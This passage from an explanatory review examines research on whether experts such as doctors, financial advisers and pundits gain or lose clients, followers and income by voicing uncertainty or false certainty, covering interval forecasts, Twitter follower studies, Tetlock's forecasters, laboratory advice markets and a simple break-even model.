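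Gaertig and Simmons had set the width of their intervals to suit a good forecast, so the intervals centred on random numbers were too narrow and would have missed the true figure more often than the stated 10% of the time. Participants had little chance of noticing this, since they got no feedback on the games they had just predicted. An adviser can therefore look honest by quoting a range and still claim far more accuracy than the evidence supports.

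The interval had about the same effect whether or not people had seen the adviser's past predictions and their results. In two of three studies, people who saw this record followed the advice less, presumably because it included misses. Gaertig and Simmons caution that people might react differently if they had followed the advice themselves and then learned that it was wrong.

### What listeners infer from each form

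The simplest explanation for why people judge advisers less favourably for saying "I am not sure" is the confidence heuristic. Listeners who know nothing else about an adviser take the phrase as a sign that a better adviser would have known. When everyone knows that the outcome is uncertain, listeners don't draw that conclusion from a range, and instead take it as a sign that the adviser has thought about how such events turn out.

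The study of other people's preferences supports the idea that an interval makes the best guess itself look more accurate. Participants estimated, for example, how many of 100 people preferred politics to sports, and then rated the accuracy of the adviser's estimate from 1 to 9. The same estimate scored 5.4 on its own, 5.7 with a 75% interval and 5.8 with a wider 95% interval. When Gaertig and Simmons accounted for these ratings, the effect of the interval on people's choices fell from 6 percentage points to 2, though this is only a correlation.

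The width of the interval made no reliable difference, and Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people mainly value seeing that an adviser has taken uncertainty into account. That would be worrying, because clients would give an adviser as much credit for an interval that is too narrow as for one that reflects the real uncertainty.

Listeners can also use an interval to check their own guess. If an adviser says there is a 95% chance that the answer lies between 46 and 66, someone who guessed 30 learns that they are probably wrong, while someone who guessed 50 learns that their guess is reasonable. In the preferences study, the 95% interval raised the share taking the adviser's number from 36% to 46% when people's own guesses lay outside it. When their guesses lay inside it, the share fell from 32% to 28%, though that drop could be due to chance. The COVID-19 study found the same pattern, but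 its drop was statistically significant.

This probably explains why the effect was smaller in sports, where the intervals were so wide that between 70% and 95% of people's guesses already lay inside them. However, participants in the preferences study rated the accuracy of their own guesses the same whether or not they saw an interval. If seeing an interval showed people that their guesses were bad, ratings should have fallen among those whose guesses lay outside it, although a rise among those whose guesses lay inside could have offset the drop.

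If a range works by correcting the listener's own guess, it will do less to help experts keep clients who have no guess, such as a patient with an unfamiliar pain or a saver who has never thought about next year's returns.

People may also react worse to "I am not sure" because it is a negative phrase. The psychologist Teigen (2025) describes two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of people thought the second forecaster meant the higher probability, even though negative phrases draw attention to the chance that the event won't happen. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* cites an earlier experiment in which positive and negative phrases led people to different judgments even when they took the phrases to mean the same probability.

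In the 2018 studies, the advisers who said they were unsure always used a negative phrase, while the adviser who was "57% confident" used a positive one, so the penalty could come partly from the word "not". Including an adviser who said "I am fairly sure" would have helped to separate the effect of negative wording from the effect of admitting uncertainty.

### When a range looks like ignorance

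The argument that a range signals knowledge holds only if the listener thinks the answer is unknowable. Rude and colleagues, whose survey linked a preference for ranges to a belief in chance, then tested this in experiments. In one, 199 people judged five statements about the total score in a basketball game: exactly 203 points, 200 to 205, 190 to 220, 170 to 230, and 140 to 260. The speakers had either watched the game three days earlier or planned to watch it that evening.

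People thought better of speakers who gave narrower answers about a game already played, but they preferred ranges that were neither very narrow nor very wide for a game that evening. The numbers were the same in both cases, but "170 to 230" is a sensible answer about a future game and a sign of poor memory in someone who has watched the game.

The way a subject is presented can also change how predictable people think it is. In another experiment, 700 people imagined hiring a stock trader and saw a share's history as a graph of either its absolute or its relative changes. Those who saw relative changes, which make prices look more random, tended to prefer and want to hire candidates who forecast a wider range. In two further experiments, people who had read an article presenting a court settlement or a weight-loss programme as unpredictable were more inclined to choose an expert who gave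 a range. An adviser who wants credit for an honest range might therefore first explain why nobody could know the exact figure.

People don't always react badly to ranges when the answer already exists. According to Gaertig and Simmons, *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) found no evidence that people trust a scientific source less when it gives a numerical range or an interval around an estimate. As its title indicates, that research concerned facts, not forecasts. The two findings are compatible if people accept that a scientist can only estimate some facts, but expect someone who watched a game to know the score. Trusting a scientific source also differs from choosing an adviser, since people rarely choose the scientist who supplies a statistic.

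An expert who gives a percentage probably needn't worry much about whether to say "70% sure", the usual wording for a gap in knowledge, or "70% chance". Woo (2025), in *The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking*, predicted that advisers who matched their wording to the kind of uncertainty would seem more competent and have more influence, but five experiments gave only limited support.

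### Experts who admit to being unsure

Some researchers have argued that it helps experts to say they are unsure, because people expect them to be certain and take more notice when they aren't. The idea comes from experiments by Karmarkar and Tormala with restaurant reviews. In an interview republished by DailyGood, Tormala describes a reviewer who gave a restaurant four out of five. In one version, the reviewer added that he was "not so certain" of the rating after a single visit. People were willing to pay more for a meal there when an expert reviewer was unsure than when he was certain.

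Løhre and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, Expertise, and Persuasion*, repeated one of the experiments with 1,018 people and did not find that result, which would have contradicted the finding that saying "I am not sure" makes advisers less credible. FORRT's database of replications has an entry, *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, named after the original paper. It lists this as the only recorded attempt at replication and as a failure.

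In the replication, experts were more persuasive when they expressed certainty, by 0.28 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.52). For reviewers who weren't experts, the advantage was 0.10 and could have been due to chance. Løhre and colleagues also varied the reason reviewers gave for being certain or uncertain, but this didn't change the effect in the way they had predicted. An expert who explains their doubt may therefore still be less persuasive than one who expresses certainty.

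The replication supports the 2018 finding on first-person doubt, though it suggests the penalty for expressing such doubt is modest rather than large. However, Løhre and colleagues looked at how persuasive a recommendation was, while Gaertig and Simmons also asked people to judge the adviser.

People can also learn from an expert's doubt even if they don't like hearing it. In other experiments by Woo, participants predicted basketball results from four statistics and then heard from an adviser. When the statistics clearly favored one team and the adviser agreed but expressed little confidence, participants often became less confident themselves. This happened most consistently when the adviser was described as an expert and participants had been much more confident than the adviser. They treated the expert's doubt as a warning that the problem was harder than it looked.

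### The appeal of a high probability

In the 2018 paper, Gaertig and Simmons concluded that "advisors do not have a realistic incentive to be overconfident". This claim is broader than their evidence. They compared an honest percentage with a flat prediction, but not with an inflated percentage. An adviser who thinks the Cubs have a 60% chance of winning would, on their results, do better to say so than to promise a win, but might do better still by saying 80%.

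In *Why Is p = .90 Better Than p = .70?*, Keren and Teigen (2001) found that lay people prefer definite predictions, with high probabilities, to more moderate ones. Gaertig and Simmons found some sign of the same preference in their 2018 studies. Participants thought better of forecasts of 73% or 85% than of forecasts close to 50%, according to INSEAD Knowledge, which Gaertig and Simmons attributed to the higher figures being more informative.

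Preferring an adviser who gives more extreme probabilities is reasonable as long as advisers give their figures honestly, because 90% is then more useful than 60%. But clients often can't tell whether an adviser is being honest, and the students in Price and Stone's study preferred the more extreme adviser even when they could see the advisers' records.

The two bodies of evidence are consistent if clients like advisers to state a probability and also like that probability to be high. Clients would then react badly to a flat prediction, with no probability attached, but well to an exaggerated probability. The obvious way to check would be to offer people a choice between an honest percentage, an inflated one and a flat prediction, but none of these experiments did so.

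Some clients also want support for a decision more than they want a forecast. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a manager who has already chosen a job candidate and may prefer to hear that this person is "definitely" rather than "probably" the best. A percentage would be more useful to that manager only if a low one could change the decision.

### The same distinction in medical wording

The same distinction may explain the medical results, though this is an interpretation rather than a finding. The parents in Bhise and colleagues' study may have taken "not sure" as a sign of a weak doctor, and a list of possible diseases as a sign of one who understood the problem, much as sports fans reacted to "I am not sure" and to a range. But patients may assume that a competent doctor could name the disease, in which case a long list would look more like ignorance of a knowable fact than a forecast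 of an uncertain event. Gaertig and Simmons also warn that people may tolerate uncertainty less in medical decisions and may prefer experts who add a clear recommendation.

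## Pundits and the size of their audience

In experiments, a client rates one adviser or decides whether to follow one piece of advice. Pundits need a large audience, which researchers can count. Most of the evidence on audience size comes from social media, where people can follow a pundit for free.

### Baseball predictions on Twitter

Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, asked why commentators who are often wrong stay popular. They suspected that people dislike uncertainty and will put up with some mistakes to avoid it. Their inspiration was Jim Cramer, a television stock-picker who told viewers that the bank Bear Stearns was fine a week before it collapsed. They studied sport instead of stock-picking because every game has a result, whereas a stock-picker can always say that a share needs more time.

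Starting a week before the 2012 baseball play-offs, the researchers collected every tweet that contained a team's name, nickname or city. This produced over a billion tweets, most of which contained no prediction. They then wrote search patterns to find phrases people use to forecast a result. A pattern might catch "the Bears will totally destroy the Dogs" but skip "the Bears will not destroy the Dogs". This left 1.6 million predictions.

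Smith and Wooten scored confidence with an existing ranking of verbs by strength, in which "shock" is stronger than "startle" and "startle" is stronger than "surprise". A tweet saying that the Bears would "destroy" the Dogs counted as confident, but one that said "beat" did not. They classed people who claimed sports expertise in their profiles as professionals if Twitter had verified their accounts, as it did for celebrities, and as amateurs otherwise. They then estimated how the number of followers varied with confidence and accuracy, adjusting for the account's age, how often it tweeted and how much it engaged with other users. The averages in the first two rows below come from a Science 2.0 report on the study.

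| | Professionals | Amateurs |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that came true | 47% | 45% |
| Average confidence score (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Extra followers for perfect accuracy | About 3.5% | About 7% |
| Extra followers for constant confidence | Almost 17% | Almost 20% |

Smith and Wooten concluded that pundits are confident because the public demands it. Confident amateurs had more followers, as confident professionals did, and television producers' choices can't explain the amateurs' result because nobody hires amateurs or puts them on air. This makes the finding better evidence of public demand than data on who gets invited onto news shows. Producers may still play a part, since the professionals used strong verbs more often than the amateurs did, as they would if networks preferred to hire people who talk that way.

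### What a strong verb measures

Smith and Wooten counted flat predictions such as "The Bears will beat the Dogs" as not confident, whereas Gaertig and Simmons used the same kind of sentence as their certain advice. Smith and Wooten's study therefore mostly compares two ways of sounding certain, and they report no separate result for people who wrote "I'm not sure" or "a 57% chance".

The stronger verb also changes the prediction, since "destroy" implies a wide margin of victory. It is also more fun to read, and fans talk that way about their own team. A follower might like any of these things without caring how sure the writer is. Smith and Wooten acknowledge part of the problem, writing that "confident" means only sounding confident and that they could not measure anyone's inner conviction. The study therefore can't identify deliberate false certainty.

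Popular accounts may also write more boldly because they already have a large audience to entertain. Most people must have followed these accounts before they saw the predictions, which came from a few weeks in one autumn, when many of the accounts were about three years old. Confidence could still have attracted these followers if the people who used strong verbs that October had always used them. Alternatively, people who write amusingly may both gain followers and choose words like "annihilate".

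The comparison between 3.5% and 17% is less meaningful than it looks, because the study measured accuracy much less reliably than style. The six verified accounts that Smith and Wooten list made between 9 and 39 predictions each. Someone who is right half the time in the long run and makes 11 predictions will quite often score below 35% or above 65% by luck alone. This noise pulls the estimated effect of accuracy towards zero. A habit of using strong verbs probably shows up more clearly in a dozen tweets, so noise reduces its estimated effect less. Also, people who followed an account before it made these predictions couldn't have been responding to how accurate they were.

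Both estimates describe extremes that hardly anyone reaches. If the 17% is the gap between never and always using a strong verb, raising the confidence score from the amateurs' average to the professionals' would be associated with about 2.7% more followers. For someone with 10,000 followers, that is around 270 people. Followers pay nothing, and Smith and Wooten call follower counts only a rough measure of demand.

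### Famous experts and overconfident ones

Kahneman based part of his prediction on Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasters. Dan Gardner and Tetlock summarise it in Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011). About 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists anonymously made some 28,000 predictions over several years, for example on whether inflation would rise, fall or stay the same. On average they did only slightly better than random guessing. *Ditch the 'Experts'* (Colvin, 2006) puts the number of forecasts at 82,361. That is nearly three times as many, so it probably counts the probability for each of three possible outcomes separately.

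The experts were also overconfident. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that events they were 90% confident about happened roughly 70% of the time. The worst forecasters, whom he named hedgehogs, tended to explain everything with one big idea and to call things certain or impossible. Those who did better, the foxes, drew on many ideas and were happy to say "maybe".

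*Expert Political Judgment* (Tetlock, 2005) reports that "balanced" thinkers, who argued "on the one hand" and "on the other", were less overconfident than other experts (a correlation of 0.37) and less prominent (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 means that style accounts for about 8% of the variation in prominence. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 59% of the less balanced half of the experts would also be in the more prominent half, compared with 41% of the more balanced half.

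Journalists have made the result sound stronger. Colvin writes that fame was the one consistent difference between experts, and that the more famous they were, the worse they performed. But Gardner and Tetlock say that good forecasters differed from bad ones in their style of thinking. The sentence from Tetlock's book that Menand quotes in *Everybody’s an Expert* is about overconfidence. It says that experts in demand "were more overconfident than their colleagues" who worked far from the limelight. An expert can be more overconfident than a colleague and still get just as many calls right, as with Carl and Ruth's share forecasts.

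Famous pundits do not always have poor records. Smith and Wooten describe PunditTracker, a website that graded 120 well-known American pundits from A to F. Cramer and the columnist George Will got an F, but the economist Nouriel Roubini, who had foreseen the collapse of the US housing market, got an A. The grades reward both accuracy and bold predictions that come true, so a cautious forecaster with a good record might not have got an A.

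Tetlock thinks the link between overconfidence and attention runs both ways. Overconfident experts may be more quotable, and they may also seek attention. In the interview he imagines a producer choosing between two guests. One confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup in Saudi Arabia, and the other weighs the forces on each side and concludes that little will probably change. He thinks the producer would obviously choose the first. That is probably right, but the first guest also has a much better story, so the example doesn't separate the appeal of confidence from the appeal of a dramatic prediction. A guest who was 99% sure that nothing would happen in Saudi Arabia would be very confident but still dull to watch.

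There is little sign that the prominent experts were faking their certainty. They were overconfident even though they gave Tetlock their probabilities anonymously and had no audience to impress. Some hedgehogs argued that their job was to influence people rather than to forecast accurately. But LeCompte reports in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book, that this motive was unrelated to whether an expert was a hedgehog or how accurate they were. The study is therefore better evidence that the media pick sincerely overconfident people than that experts benefit from feigning certainty. The effect on the audience is the same either way, but a calibrated expert who started to exaggerate might not get the same reward as one who was sincerely overconfident.

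The economist Robin Hanson doubts that audiences come to pundits for forecasts. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), he argues that people want entertainment, something clever to quote and a connection with someone impressive who shares their outlook. Hedgehogs suit these purposes because they are easy to understand and classify. He says a reporter told him that a large media firm in Washington had dropped a project to collect pundits' track records because readers weren't interested. The story is second-hand, but Hanson's argument fits the baseball data at least as well as a dislike of uncertainty does. If he is right, pundits who admit doubt could keep most of their audience by being entertaining in some other way.

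### How far uncertain science news spreads

In *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024) studied English-language tweets about research findings. They collected tweets from late 2017 to early 2023 that contained phrases such as "study shows" or "new paper". They scored each tweet's certainty using a language model trained on scientific findings that people had rated. The main analysis covered 2.16 million tweets by 888,352 users.

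Many of these users had posted more than once, so the team could compare tweets by the same person. A tweet one standard deviation more uncertain than the user's average got about 4% fewer retweets. Between users, those whose tweets were one standard deviation more uncertain on average got about 10% fewer retweets.

The 4% figure is the more useful one because it can't come from popular people having a bolder style, which the baseball study didn't check for. It depends somewhat on the adjustments, though, and was 2% before the team accounted for features such as length (uncertain tweets tended to be longer, and longer tweets spread further).

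Tweets by the same person still differ in what they report. A finding that a scientist can state firmly may be more important than one that needs a "might", and people may share it for that reason. Some of the paper's examples of very certain tweets are also about heated topics. One says that a study proves there is no need for a fourth vaccine dose, and another uses research on gender dysphoria to attack "transgender extremists". The team adjusted for emotional and moral words, but counting them won't capture everything that makes a controversy spread.

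The software also measured certainty only roughly. The team had people rate the 50 tweets it scored as most certain and the 50 it scored as least certain, and their ratings correlated at only 0.42 with the software's scores. Errors like these would normally make the link between certainty and retweets look weaker than it is.

To test cause and effect, Stavrova and colleagues ran an experiment with 292 people. They took ten of the tweets and had ChatGPT write a more certain and a less certain version of each. In one original tweet, a probiotic "may increase" the absorption of amino acids. In the certain version, a study "unequivocally demonstrates" that it "significantly enhances" absorption, and in the uncertain version, a study "suggests" that it "might potentially enhance" it. Each person read five certain and five uncertain tweets, and never saw both versions of the same one.

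| Rating (1 to 7) | Certain version | Uncertain version | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would share it | 3.26 | 2.99 | 0.22 |
| Trust the information | 4.38 | 3.91 | 0.39 |

People also expected the uncertain tweets to be less useful and less interesting to their followers. The probiotic example is a clear case of false certainty, because the original tweet said only "may". The experiment therefore comes closer than the baseball study to testing whether exaggeration helps pundits, and it did help a little. But the uncertain version said "might potentially", which hedges twice, and nobody rated the original wording. Readers may have liked the exaggeration or just disliked the clumsy hedging. On average, people leaned against sharing either version, and they only said what they would do.

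Stavrova and colleagues also review earlier research, which had more mixed results. Readers of the *New York Times* were less likely to recommend comments that contained more uncertain language. But members of the US House of Representatives had higher public approval when they expressed more uncertainty in debates, and people found online restaurant reviews more reliable when they included some doubt. Stavrova and colleagues note that their own measure mostly picked up verbal hedges such as "might", so their result may not apply to numerical ranges and percentages, which people accepted more readily in earlier studies.

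### Forecasters who publish probabilities

Weather forecasters are the most familiar evidence that audiences don't punish every kind of uncertainty. Millions of people check the chance of rain, and Gardner and Tetlock rank weather forecasters among the best-calibrated professionals, alongside expert bridge players. However, a public weather service doesn't have to compete for viewers with a rival who promises sunshine. Television stations do compete, and Hanson says they don't usually choose their weather forecasters for accuracy.

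Before the 2012 US presidential election, Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 75% chance of winning. When a television pundit criticised him, Silver offered to bet the pundit that Obama would win, with the loser giving $1,000 to the Red Cross. The offer was consistent with his forecast, though Smith and Wooten describe it as a moment of bravado. With a 75% chance of winning, an even $1,000 bet gains $500 on average but still loses one time in four. Silver was sure of his probability but unsure of the result, the combination that did well in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments.

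Silver later started a newsletter, Silver Bulletin. In August 2024 he reported in *SBSQ #11b* that it was about to pass 167,000 free and paid subscribers and had gained about 1,800 a day since he started running his election model. Subscriptions were already running at three times what he had expected. Earlier that year, his forecast for the college basketball tournament had tripled the number of paying subscribers "basically overnight".

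The jump after the basketball forecast is the best evidence here that people will pay for probabilities, because it was sudden and followed a particular product. The growth in summer 2024 is harder to interpret, since interest in any election coverage rises before a presidential vote, and Silver expected many people to cancel afterwards. He also thought a lot of readers had come for him personally, and he writes forceful opinions as well as running models. His readers may also value exact odds more than most people do, since he describes them as somewhat "gambling-adjacent".

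By the 2026 midterm elections, only Silver's paying subscribers could see each party's chances of controlling the House and Senate, though anyone could read about the polling averages (Silver and McKown-Dawson, 2026, *FLIPR 2026 midterm election forecast*). These probabilities typically came from 40,000 simulated elections. The paywall suggests that Silver didn't think readers disliked probabilities, but it doesn't show how many people paid.

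Hedging didn't keep Nate Silver out of the news either. A week before the vote, Newsweek's *Nate Silver’s midterm predictions on "end of the Trump era" and AI* (2026) reported his view that a result in line with the polls would "in some ways" end the Trump era. He also described how Democrats could lose several of the closest Senate races. The headline mentioned the end of the era but left out his conditions, so people who read only the headline saw a bolder forecast than he had made. This may be common, and an expert who hedges honestly can still benefit when an editor removes the hedges.

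After the election, Silver argued publicly over who deserved credit with Tarek Mansour, the head of Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Boniello (2026), in *Nate Silver Brawls With Kalshi CEO Over Who Deserves Credit*, reports that Mansour had promoted his industry's role in forecasting the midterms. Kalshi's prices also work as probabilities, so both sides were offering uncertain forecasts.

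Strength In Numbers, a smaller newsletter, has also grown. When G. Elliott Morris began working on it in earnest in March 2025, it had 7,000 readers, and its host, Substack, estimated that paid subscriptions would bring in less than $20,000 a year. By October 2026, it had over 77,000 subscribers. Morris and Nir (2026) say in *The future of media belongs to the Sickos* that the newsletter has just had its best quarter for both subscribers and revenue, even as the *Wall Street Journal* reports that the newsletter boom is slowing.

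Nir's own election newsletter, The Downballot, also had its best quarter, so the midterms may explain much of the growth. Morris also sells polling analysis and commentary. His success and Silver's show that a forecaster can be open about uncertainty and build a paying audience, but nobody knows how many subscribers they would have had if they had made predictions without admitting uncertainty. These examples also leave out people who published careful probabilities and attracted no readers.

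The one prominent failure is FiveThirtyEight, the site that Silver founded and that made election models popular. Disney closed it in March 2025. About two-thirds of its staff had already lost their jobs less than two years earlier, when Silver left, according to CJR's *Super Model* (2025). In remarks quoted by FlowingData, Silver blamed a shortage of people working on products and strategy, not the probabilities. He has an interest in that explanation, since he sells the same kind of forecast, but even before the closure he had complained that the site had no business model during his years at Disney. If he is right, FiveThirtyEight had an audience but never found a way to make money from it.

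## When false certainty earns money and when it does not

Kahneman's prediction assumes that confidence leads to income. For that to happen, clients have to think better of the more confident expert and then act on that opinion in a way that earns the expert money.

### From a good opinion to income

A client who thinks well of an expert can choose that expert over a rival, stay longer, recommend them to others or pay more. Sounding sure may help with one of these and hurt another. For example, an adviser who promises 8% a year might sign up more clients and then lose them in the first bad year.

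Researchers have measured only some of these steps. In the table, "assumed" means that none of the studies described so far measured the step.

| Step | Doctors | Financial advisers | Pundits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being chosen | Preference between two films, mostly for the doctor who voiced more doubt | Preference between invented advisers, with mixed results | Follower counts, somewhat higher for people who used stronger verbs |
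| Being kept | Stated likelihood of coming back, with no detectable change | Stated willingness to rehire, but not after a forecast had failed | Assumed |
| Being recommended | Assumed | Assumed | Retweets, slightly fewer for uncertain tweets |
| Being paid more | Assumed | Hypothetical fees, in an experiment that didn't vary confidence | Newsletter sales, with no surer rival for comparison |

For doctors and financial advisers, the evidence for even the measured steps comes from what people said they would do. The data on pundits record real behaviour, but that behaviour is following and retweeting, which are free.

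Which step matters most depends on how the expert earns money. An adviser who charges 1% a year on a $200,000 account makes $2,000 in the first year and $20,000 over ten years if the balance stays level. The other $18,000 depends on keeping the client, so exaggerating to win clients is a bad bargain if it drives them away a year later. A hospital doctor on a fixed salary earns the same whether or not patients prefer her. If sounding sure benefits her, it probably does so by shortening the consultation, since explaining doubt takes time.

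### A break-even condition

A simple condition, meant only as an illustration, shows what the answer depends on. False certainty pays when

g > p × q × L

where g is the extra income from sounding sure, p is the chance of being wrong, q is the chance that the client finds out, and L is the added loss from having been sure. L leaves out whatever the expert would have lost anyway, because some clients also leave an honest adviser whose forecast fails.

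Suppose that sounding sure earns an expert an extra $100, the expert is wrong 30% of the time, and being caught costs an extra $1,000. If every client found out about every mistake, the expected loss would be $300, and exaggerating would leave the expert $200 worse off on average. If only one client in ten finds out about a mistake, the expected loss is $30, and the expert comes out $70 ahead. The expert breaks even when q, the chance that a client finds out about a mistake, is one third.

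False certainty is more tempting for illnesses that go away by themselves, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a confident diagnosis saves a doctor a few minutes worth $10. When a patient has a cough, the doctor may be wrong 30% of the time, but perhaps only 2% of misdiagnosed patients find out, and each might cost her $100 in lost goodwill. Her expected loss per diagnosis is 60 cents. When a patient has a sudden severe headache, she might miss a bleed only once in 200 cases, but 90% of those patients find out, and each costs her $100,000. Her expected loss is then $450.

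Experts can also misjudge how much they stand to lose. Someone who is wrong 30% of the time but believes the figure is 5% will expect to lose at most $50 in the first example, and will see no reason to hold back even if every client checks. Moore and Bazerman (2022) point out in *Leadership & overconfidence* that overconfidence wins approval at once, while its harms come later and are easy to discount.

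### Selling guesses to strangers

The best evidence that confidence brings in money comes from a laboratory market. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had volunteers sell advice to other volunteers. New Scientist described what appear to be the same experiments two years earlier, in a report that Crossing Wall Street reposted as *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*. Buyers earned cash for correctly guessing people's weight from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four advisers.

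Before choosing an adviser, buyers saw how confident each one was but not which weight ranges the adviser had picked. *We're Swayed by Confidence More than Expertise* (Ariely, 2009) gives an example in which one adviser might put a 70% chance on 170 to 179 pounds and 15% on each of the neighbouring ranges, while another put 100% on a single range. The buyer would see only "70, 15, 15" and "100".

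The more confident advisers sold more from the start. Advisers gave narrower answers as the rounds went on, but according to Ariely these were no more accurate. In later rounds, buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Advisers therefore profited from sounding sure even though buyers sometimes found out that they had been wrong.

At first, the buyers were reasonable to rely on confidence, since they had nothing else to judge by and, as Moore pointed out, people do give narrower answers on subjects they know well. Their mistake was to keep giving confidence so much weight after it had proved unreliable.

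Radzevick and Moore also tested how competition affects overconfidence. In a second study, each buyer dealt with a single adviser and decided whether to buy. Advisers were still overconfident, and their overconfidence still helped them sell, but they exaggerated less than advisers with rivals, and their answers no longer narrowed steadily. A third study found that competition increased overconfidence even when some advisers were better than others.

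Moore and Bazerman call this escalation a confidence "arms race". Suppose two advisers share 100 clients equally when both are honest. If only one exaggerates, that adviser gets 65 clients and the other gets 35. Exaggerating brings in 15 more clients whatever the rival does, so an honest adviser can't stop the race alone. But if both exaggerate, they are back to 50 each, and clients can no longer tell a strong forecast from a weak one.

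The market is closer to Kahneman's claim than any of the medical or financial studies, because people spent their own winnings on advice and could switch to another seller. But the sellers were amateurs guessing strangers' weights, and they had no licence to lose. The buyers also couldn't see the advice before they bought it, whereas a patient or investor hears what the expert says and can judge whether it makes sense as well as how sure the expert sounds.

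Moore and Bazerman describe another experiment, in which Tenney, Logg and Moore gave people a maths test and told some, regardless of their scores, that they had done well and others that they had done badly. Observers knew that this feedback was random, but when they bet real money on who would do better in the next test, they favoured the confident group. The two groups performed similarly, so the observers lost money. Their mistake was to believe that confidence improves performance, which is different from believing that a confident adviser knows more, but either belief would lead a client to pay for confidence.

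Experts who say they will probably fail can also attract money. Jeff Bezos told prospective early investors in Amazon that there was a 70% chance they would lose everything. Moore and Bazerman cite him as a model of honest confidence. His success is weak evidence that candour attracts money, since we rarely hear about founders who gave the same warning and raised nothing. The potential return was also very large, so a 30% chance of success was still a good bet.

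### When clients can check

Sah and colleagues tested how clients respond to confident advisers after learning whether the advice was right. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of the head and shoulders. More accurate guesses improved their chances of winning a $100 prize. They could revise their guesses after hearing from an invented adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body. The adviser was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and was either right or wrong about all of the first five photographs. Participants saw the true weight each time.

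The second experiment, with 377 people, used five photographs. Some participants learned for free how accurate the adviser had been, others could pay to find out, and the rest never learned. The table gives the advisers' average credibility on a five-point scale.

| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: always right | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Experiment 1: always wrong | 2.23 | 2.84 |
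| Experiment 2: always right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| Experiment 2: always wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Experiment 2: nothing about accuracy | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When people could see that the adviser was wrong, confidence subtracted about 0.6 points. When they could see that the adviser was right, it added 0.3 points in the first experiment and a statistically insignificant 0.1 in the second. When they did not learn whether the adviser was right, it added 0.3 points for good and bad advice alike.

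If ratings change in proportion to the share of correct answers, these figures imply that confidence improves an adviser's ratings above roughly 65% accuracy in the first experiment and 80% in the second. An adviser who claims to be 95% sure and is right 85% of the time would still benefit, even with clients who check everything. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments met an adviser who was right only some of the time.

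The wrong advisers were also unusually easy to catch, because someone whose guesses really had a 95% chance of being right would miss five in a row only about once in three million times. A more typical exaggerator, who says 95% and is right 75% of the time, would get all five right in nearly a quarter of cases, and clients who checked that record would conclude that the adviser was excellent.

This helps explain why Price and Stone's students preferred the overconfident adviser despite seeing the results. Sah and colleagues note that this adviser added only about 15 percentage points to the honest figure, saying 80% instead of 65%, for example, and always predicted the same direction as the honest adviser. The students also didn't have to make their own forecasts, so they had less reason to track the advisers' accuracy carefully. A modest exaggeration that clients don't notice may therefore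 earn advisers money even where feedback is free.

### When checking costs money

When feedback cost one lottery ticket per photograph, out of a maximum of two that participants could win, they bought it only 22% of the time. The price was high, especially as the feedback came after the final guess and could help only with later photographs. But checking advice is demanding for real clients too. Patients have to see another doctor, and investors have to compare years of their adviser's results with the market.

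People were less likely to check confident advisers, even when those advisers were wrong. On average, people with an unconfident adviser bought feedback for 1.6 of the five photographs, compared with 0.6 for those with a confident one. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often they bought it.

The condition treats q as fixed, but this result suggests that sounding sure lowers it. Clients checked hesitant advisers about 32% of the time. If an adviser used that rate to judge the risk of being caught, exaggerating would barely break even in the first example, because the expected loss would be about $95 against a gain of $100. If clients check confident advisers only 13% of the time, the expected loss falls to about $38, and the adviser keeps most of the gain.

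Confidence also affected behaviour more than opinions. Like Gaertig and Simmons, Sah and colleagues measured behaviour by the weight of advice. When feedback cost money, people rated confident and unconfident advisers about equally credible, but moved their estimates 0.77 of the way towards the confident advisers' advice and 0.54 of the way towards the others'. With no feedback, the figures were 0.93 and 0.60. People who say they are wary of a confident stranger may follow the advice anyway, perhaps because they have no better information. Ratings can therefore understate the value of confidence to an adviser whose income depends on clients taking the advice.

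When feedback was free, only advisers' accuracy reliably affected how much they influenced people. This is the best reason to think feedback would help honest experts. However, participants couldn't dismiss their adviser or hire another, so the experiments measured influence and credibility rather than income.

### Keeping claims vague

Experts are less likely to be caught if they make claims that are hard to check. Moore and Bazerman give the example of Joe Biden's promise to "build back better" after the pandemic. If he had promised a particular rate of economic growth, voters could have told whether he had failed. Likewise, a pundit can predict "serious trouble" for a government with total confidence but not say when it will come.

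*Why do experts give simple advice?* (Davies, 2022) uses a mathematical model to analyse a related choice. An expert advises someone whether to take an action that may turn out well or badly. The expert can simply say "do it", or can add a condition, such as "buy the shares if interest rates fall". The condition predicts the result only if the expert is competent. Adding one therefore improves a competent expert's advice, but it also lets the client test the expert by comparing the condition with what happens.

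In the model, the expert gives simple advice when her income is "sufficiently concave" in the client's belief that she is competent, which means that losing some reputation lowers her income much more than gaining the same amount raises it. To take invented figures, suppose clients think there is a 50% chance that an expert is competent, and pay her $80,000 a year. They would pay $100,000 if they were sure she was competent and nothing if they were sure she wasn't. A test that settled the question would leave her with an average of $50,000 if the clients' 50% is accurate. She should avoid the test unless better advice is worth at least $30,000 to her in some other way.

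An unknown expert may gain from the same test. If clients currently pay $20,000 and would pay $100,000 for proven competence, the test raises the expert's average income to $50,000. Davies's model is about the conditions experts attach to their advice rather than the confidence they state, and "buy the shares" is not necessarily false certainty. But under the model, experts have a financial reason to leave out the "ifs" even if clients don't dislike doubt.

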